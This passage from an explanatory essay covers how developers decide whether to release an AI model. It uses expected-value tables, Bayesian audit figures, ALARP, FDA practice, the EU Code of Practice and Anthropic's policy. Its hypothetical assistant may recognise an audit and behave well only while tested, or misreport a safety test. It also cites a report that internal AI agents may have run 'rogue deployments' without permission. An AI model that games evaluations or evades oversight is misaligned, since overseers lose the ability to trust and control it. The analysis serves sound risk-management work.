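The formula also gives a different answer if the developer counts only its own losses. If other people would bear nine tenths of L, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 9.2%. Counting everyone's losses corrects this, but small conveniences for millions of users could still outweigh, in the formula, the death of someone who never used the product. People who object to that trade-off need a separate limit on the risk to any one person.

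The formula is least reliable for catastrophes because nobody can estimate L well for them. The break-even probability is almost inversely proportional to L, so a tenfold error in L causes a roughly tenfold error in that probability. Risk also accumulates across releases, so a developer that accepts a 1% chance of danger in each of twenty independent releases has an 18% chance of releasing at least one dangerous model. If the harm is irreversible, the gains from the other nineteen may never make up for it. For such harms, setting a fixed cap on the total probability over many releases is safer than repeating the calculation for each one.

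### Five verdicts on one assistant

The next table applies an assumed bar of 0.80 to the scores and the 1% bar to the probabilities of danger.

| Method | Result | Verdict | Assumption behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.30 | Fail | Nothing can make up for a dangerous capability |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.83 | Pass | Any good result can make up for it |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | Fail | Good results can make up for it, but only partly |
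| Bayesian, simple | 0.55% | Pass | A dangerous assistant could not recognise the audit |
| Bayesian, with test recognition | 2.6% | Fail | It would have a 20% chance of recognising the audit and behaving well |

The two means lead to different decisions only because of where the bar is set. If the bar were 0.75, both would pass, and the developer can't tell how much more harm to expect from a score of 0.75 than from one of 0.80.

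The minimum rule fails the assistant because of a capability whose risk the safeguards may already contain. If the developer replaces the separate capability and safeguard scores with the misuse pathway score of 0.987, all three scoring rules pass the assistant, provided that account bans and the response to breaches work.

The two Bayesian verdicts differ only because they use different values for the chance of recognition. The posterior crosses 1% when that chance is about 4%, so two people who disagree about the release may be disagreeing about whether the chance is above or below 4%.

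Both Bayesian figures concern only the hypothesis that the assistant commits a severe act in at least one session per 1,000, so neither covers the whole risk. An assistant could pass with a figure of 0.55% and still help an attacker, misreport a safety test or harm a vulnerable user.

### Acceptance rules in use

British safety law requires employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if it already meets a fixed bar. In a 1949 case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The safety regulator also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

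Suppose an extra safeguard costs $2 million and would remove a 1% chance of a $100 million loss. It saves $1 million on average, so a plain cost-benefit comparison would reject it. Under ALARP the developer would probably have to add it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. The law does not set a fixed ratio, so this conclusion could be disputed.

Medicines regulators accept serious risks if the benefit is large enough. Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assess the severity of the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each of these, they record the evidence and its uncertainties separately from their conclusions. The decision can depend on who gets the drug. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960, but in 1998 the FDA approved it for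 a painful complication of leprosy, with controls on distribution and strict measures to prevent pregnancy. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the patients who benefit from a medicine are usually the ones exposed to its risks, while the victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, sets out a procedure for the most capable models sold in Europe. The Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

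A company that signs the Code defines measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least on capabilities, and explains how it will use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It may proceed only if every identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again. Judging the overall risk is useful because ten risks could each be just below their limits and still be unacceptable together.

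The judgement must include a safety margin. The European Commission lists reasons for one, such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and attackers getting around the protections. If the invented developer required its estimate to be at most 0.5%, half of the 1% bar, the simple Bayesian figure of 0.55% would fail. The developer should not add a margin for test recognition to the 2.6% figure, because that figure already allows for it.

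The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Each company writes and justifies its own criteria, so two companies could follow the same procedure with the same evidence and reach opposite decisions.

Anthropic's rule depends partly on other developers. Its policy distinguishes *absolute risk*, the risk that remains after Anthropic's own protections, from *marginal risk*, which accounts for the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Anthropic's February 2026 report instead used "absolute" to mean the industry-wide risk if every developer had similar models and practices. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the policy requires approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic can therefore declare the industry's risk unacceptably high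 and still proceed.

Marginal risk is reasonable to consider, but every company could use it to justify deploying a dangerous model. Suppose ten companies offer equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. Withdrawing any single model would change nothing, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, however high the risk from all ten. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem. Anthropic promises that if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay its own such models until its protections match theirs.

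Anthropic also applies what it calls a "societal cost-benefit test". In February it concluded that its work passed, because the risks were low and staying at the frontier let it develop safety practices, inform policymakers and support beneficial uses such as scientific research. It didn't quantify the risks or the benefits, so a reader can't tell how much risk would fail the test. The benefits also come from remaining a leading AI company, so they are relevant to whether Anthropic should exist but of little help in deciding whether to release a particular model now or a month later.

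### Between release and refusal

A developer that can restrict a release has a third option, so the 1% bar is no longer enough to make the decision. Suppose the invented developer could offer the assistant only to companies, for office work, with narrow permissions. This would keep 40% of the benefit and remove 90% of the loss.

| Option | Benefit if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected value at 0.55% | Expected value at 2.6% |
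|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | B | 99B | 0.45B | −1.60B |
| Restricted release | 0.4B | 9.9B | 0.34B | 0.13B |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best if the probability of danger is below about 0.7%, and restricted release is best from there to about 3.9%. Above that, the developer should hold back. At 2.6%, full release has a large expected loss, while restricted release has a small expected gain. But the table includes only the loss from severe acts, so restricted release is better than holding back only if the total expected loss from misuse, false reports and harm to vulnerable users is less than 0.13B.

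Developers can restrict use of a model by their own staff as well as by the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. He also announced a pause in general release until the company had improved its misuse classifiers. Anthropic also delayed training its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that no specific incident prompted this delay and that it was meant to allow time to improve security and alignment.

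*Staged release* starts with few users and adds more as evidence builds up. The European Commission's examples are vetting early users, expanding access in response to monitoring, and not letting people download the model's weights at first. Holding back the weights matters because a company cannot take them back once people have downloaded them.

Suppose the assistant's first stage covers 10,000 real sessions, and monitoring would catch half of any severe acts. A dangerous assistant would commit about ten, and monitoring would have about a 0.7% chance of catching none of them. If the developer saw none, its estimated probability that the assistant is dangerous would fall from 2.6% to about 0.02%, provided that the assistant doesn't recognise the first stage as a trial.

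The drawback of staging is that a dangerous assistant would commit those ten acts against real people, so it is suitable only if the developer has limited the harm any one act can do. Staging also works poorly for slow harms, since a month of sessions without incident is little evidence about how a year of conversations affects a vulnerable user.

More testing is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision. Suppose restriction were impossible, so that at 2.6% the developer would hold back. It could commission a harder-to-recognise audit that 90% of dangerous assistants would fail and every safe one would pass. After a pass, the probability of danger would be about 0.27% and the developer would release. The expected value of having this option is:

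0.974B − (0.026 × 0.10 × 99B) ≈ 0.72B

Decision analysts call this the *value of information*. The developer should run the audit if its total cost, including the benefit lost through delay, is less than 0.72B.

If a dangerous assistant that recognised the original audit once would always recognise it again, repeating that audit would be worth nothing, because the developer would hold back after either result. Even a clean result would lower the probability only to 2.2%, which is still above 1%. If restricted release is possible, the new audit is worth 0.58B and the repeat about 0.04B. The repeat has some value in this case because a bad result would stop the restricted release. The developer could also run the new audit during the restricted release, so testing would not delay all the benefit.

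### What "low" means

A decision rule with a 1% bar is hard to apply to a risk that somebody has only called "low". Such words can hide large differences in judgment. After a 1951 report described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility", the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

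AI developers' ratings leave similar room for interpretation. In February, Anthropic rated one risk "very low", two "very low but not negligible" and a fourth "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", then summarised all four as "low". A reader can't tell whether "not negligible" makes a risk higher than plain "very low" or only adds a caution. The fourth rating also combines the level of risk with confidence in the assessment. The European Commission accepts estimates in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, as well as in numbers.

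Defining the words helps only if the definitions are precise enough for the decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for any probability from 0 to 10%. On that scale, both of the invented developer's Bayesian estimates are "very unlikely", although one passes the 1% bar and the other fails.

Some experts prefer to describe risk in words because a number would suggest precision they don't have. They can express that uncertainty with a range, such as "between 0.5% and 5% over the first year, for an incident that kills at least ten people." Readers can compare a range with a risk threshold and later check it against experience.

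### The decision record

The developer should write down its rule before it sees any results. Two of the five methods pass the assistant and three fail it, so a developer that chose its method afterwards could justify either decision. If the developer later finds a good reason to change the rule, it should record both versions and the decision under each.

Sensitivity checks show how much the decision depends on contestable inputs. Giving the value at which the decision reverses is usually more informative than trying a few alternatives. For full release, the simple Bayesian estimate passes if L is less than about 180 times B, but the estimate that allows for test recognition passes only if L is less than about 38 times B. Changing the method is also a useful check. Of the 21 people who tried the dashboard built by Emmerson and colleagues, 15 agreed that it encouraged them to test other settings.

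The record should also name anyone who disagreed, and give their reasons and what would change their mind. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their disagreements with its risk reports. It sends internal feedback to the executives who make the decision, and then to the board and the trust. The European Commission considers staff being able to challenge decisions about risk one sign of a healthy risk culture.

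A lack of published dissent is weak evidence of agreement, because companies often influence what outsiders publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They could not veto the report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of the company's private information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. It still published its conclusion that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

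Finally, the record needs to state what would trigger a review. Under the Code, a company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model or its use changes materially, if a similar model has a serious incident or near miss, or if new findings cast doubt on the tests. Even if none of these happens, it must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

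The hypothetical developer's record might look like this. In it, the three other pathways have an assumed expected loss of 0.08B under the restrictions, which reduces the expected gain from 0.13B to 0.05B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Restricted release to 20 companies for three months, for office work only. Conversations end after 30 minutes, and users confirm every payment and deletion. |
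| Rule, fixed before testing | Choose the option with the highest expected value, but forbid any use that lacks a mandatory test. |
| Main estimates | 2.6% chance that the assistant is dangerous; expected gain of 0.05B |
| Untested | Long personal conversations, which the release terms forbid |
| Sensitivity | Holding back becomes the better choice if the chance of test recognition is above about 25%, instead of the assumed 20%. |
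| Dissent | The head of security would wait for the new audit, because the 20% is a guess and the decision reverses at 25%. |
| Conditions for expansion | A clean result from the harder-to-recognise audit and no severe act in the first 10,000 sessions |
| Triggers for review | Any severe act; a banned user who returns; a change to the model, its tools or its safeguards; evidence that the assistant recognises tests more often than assumed |
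| Power to stop the release | The head of security, without further approval |
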